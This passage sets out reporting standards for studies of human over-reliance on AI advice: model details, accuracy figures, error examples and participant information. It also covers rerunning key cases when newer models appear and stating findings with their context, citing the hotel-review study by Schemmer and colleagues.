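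Readers of a study on over-reliance need at least the following:

- the exact model version, its settings and tools, and the dates of the experiment
- the AI's accuracy on the test items and, separately, on ordinary work of the same kind
- examples of each type of error, with the share of people who caught it
- what the AI did, what people could see, and when they could stop or undo its work
- people's skill at the task, their experience with AI, and what they knew about its accuracy
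- counts of right and wrong first answers, AI outputs and final answers, so that others can calculate a different measure

Iacono argues that claims about what a model can do go out of date quickly, while findings about trust or ways of working may last longer. When a newer model appears, researchers can rerun a small set of the most important cases instead of the whole study. For over-reliance, that set should include cases where people accepted the AI's errors. If the new model gets them all right, the old acceptance rate is of little use for judging over-reliance on that model until researchers find the errors it does make.

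*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends including the people, task, AI and comparison in the statement of a finding. For example, a statement of Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review result would mention the online participants, the review classifier and the fact that half of the advice in the test was wrong, rather than just "people over-rely on AI 28% of the time".
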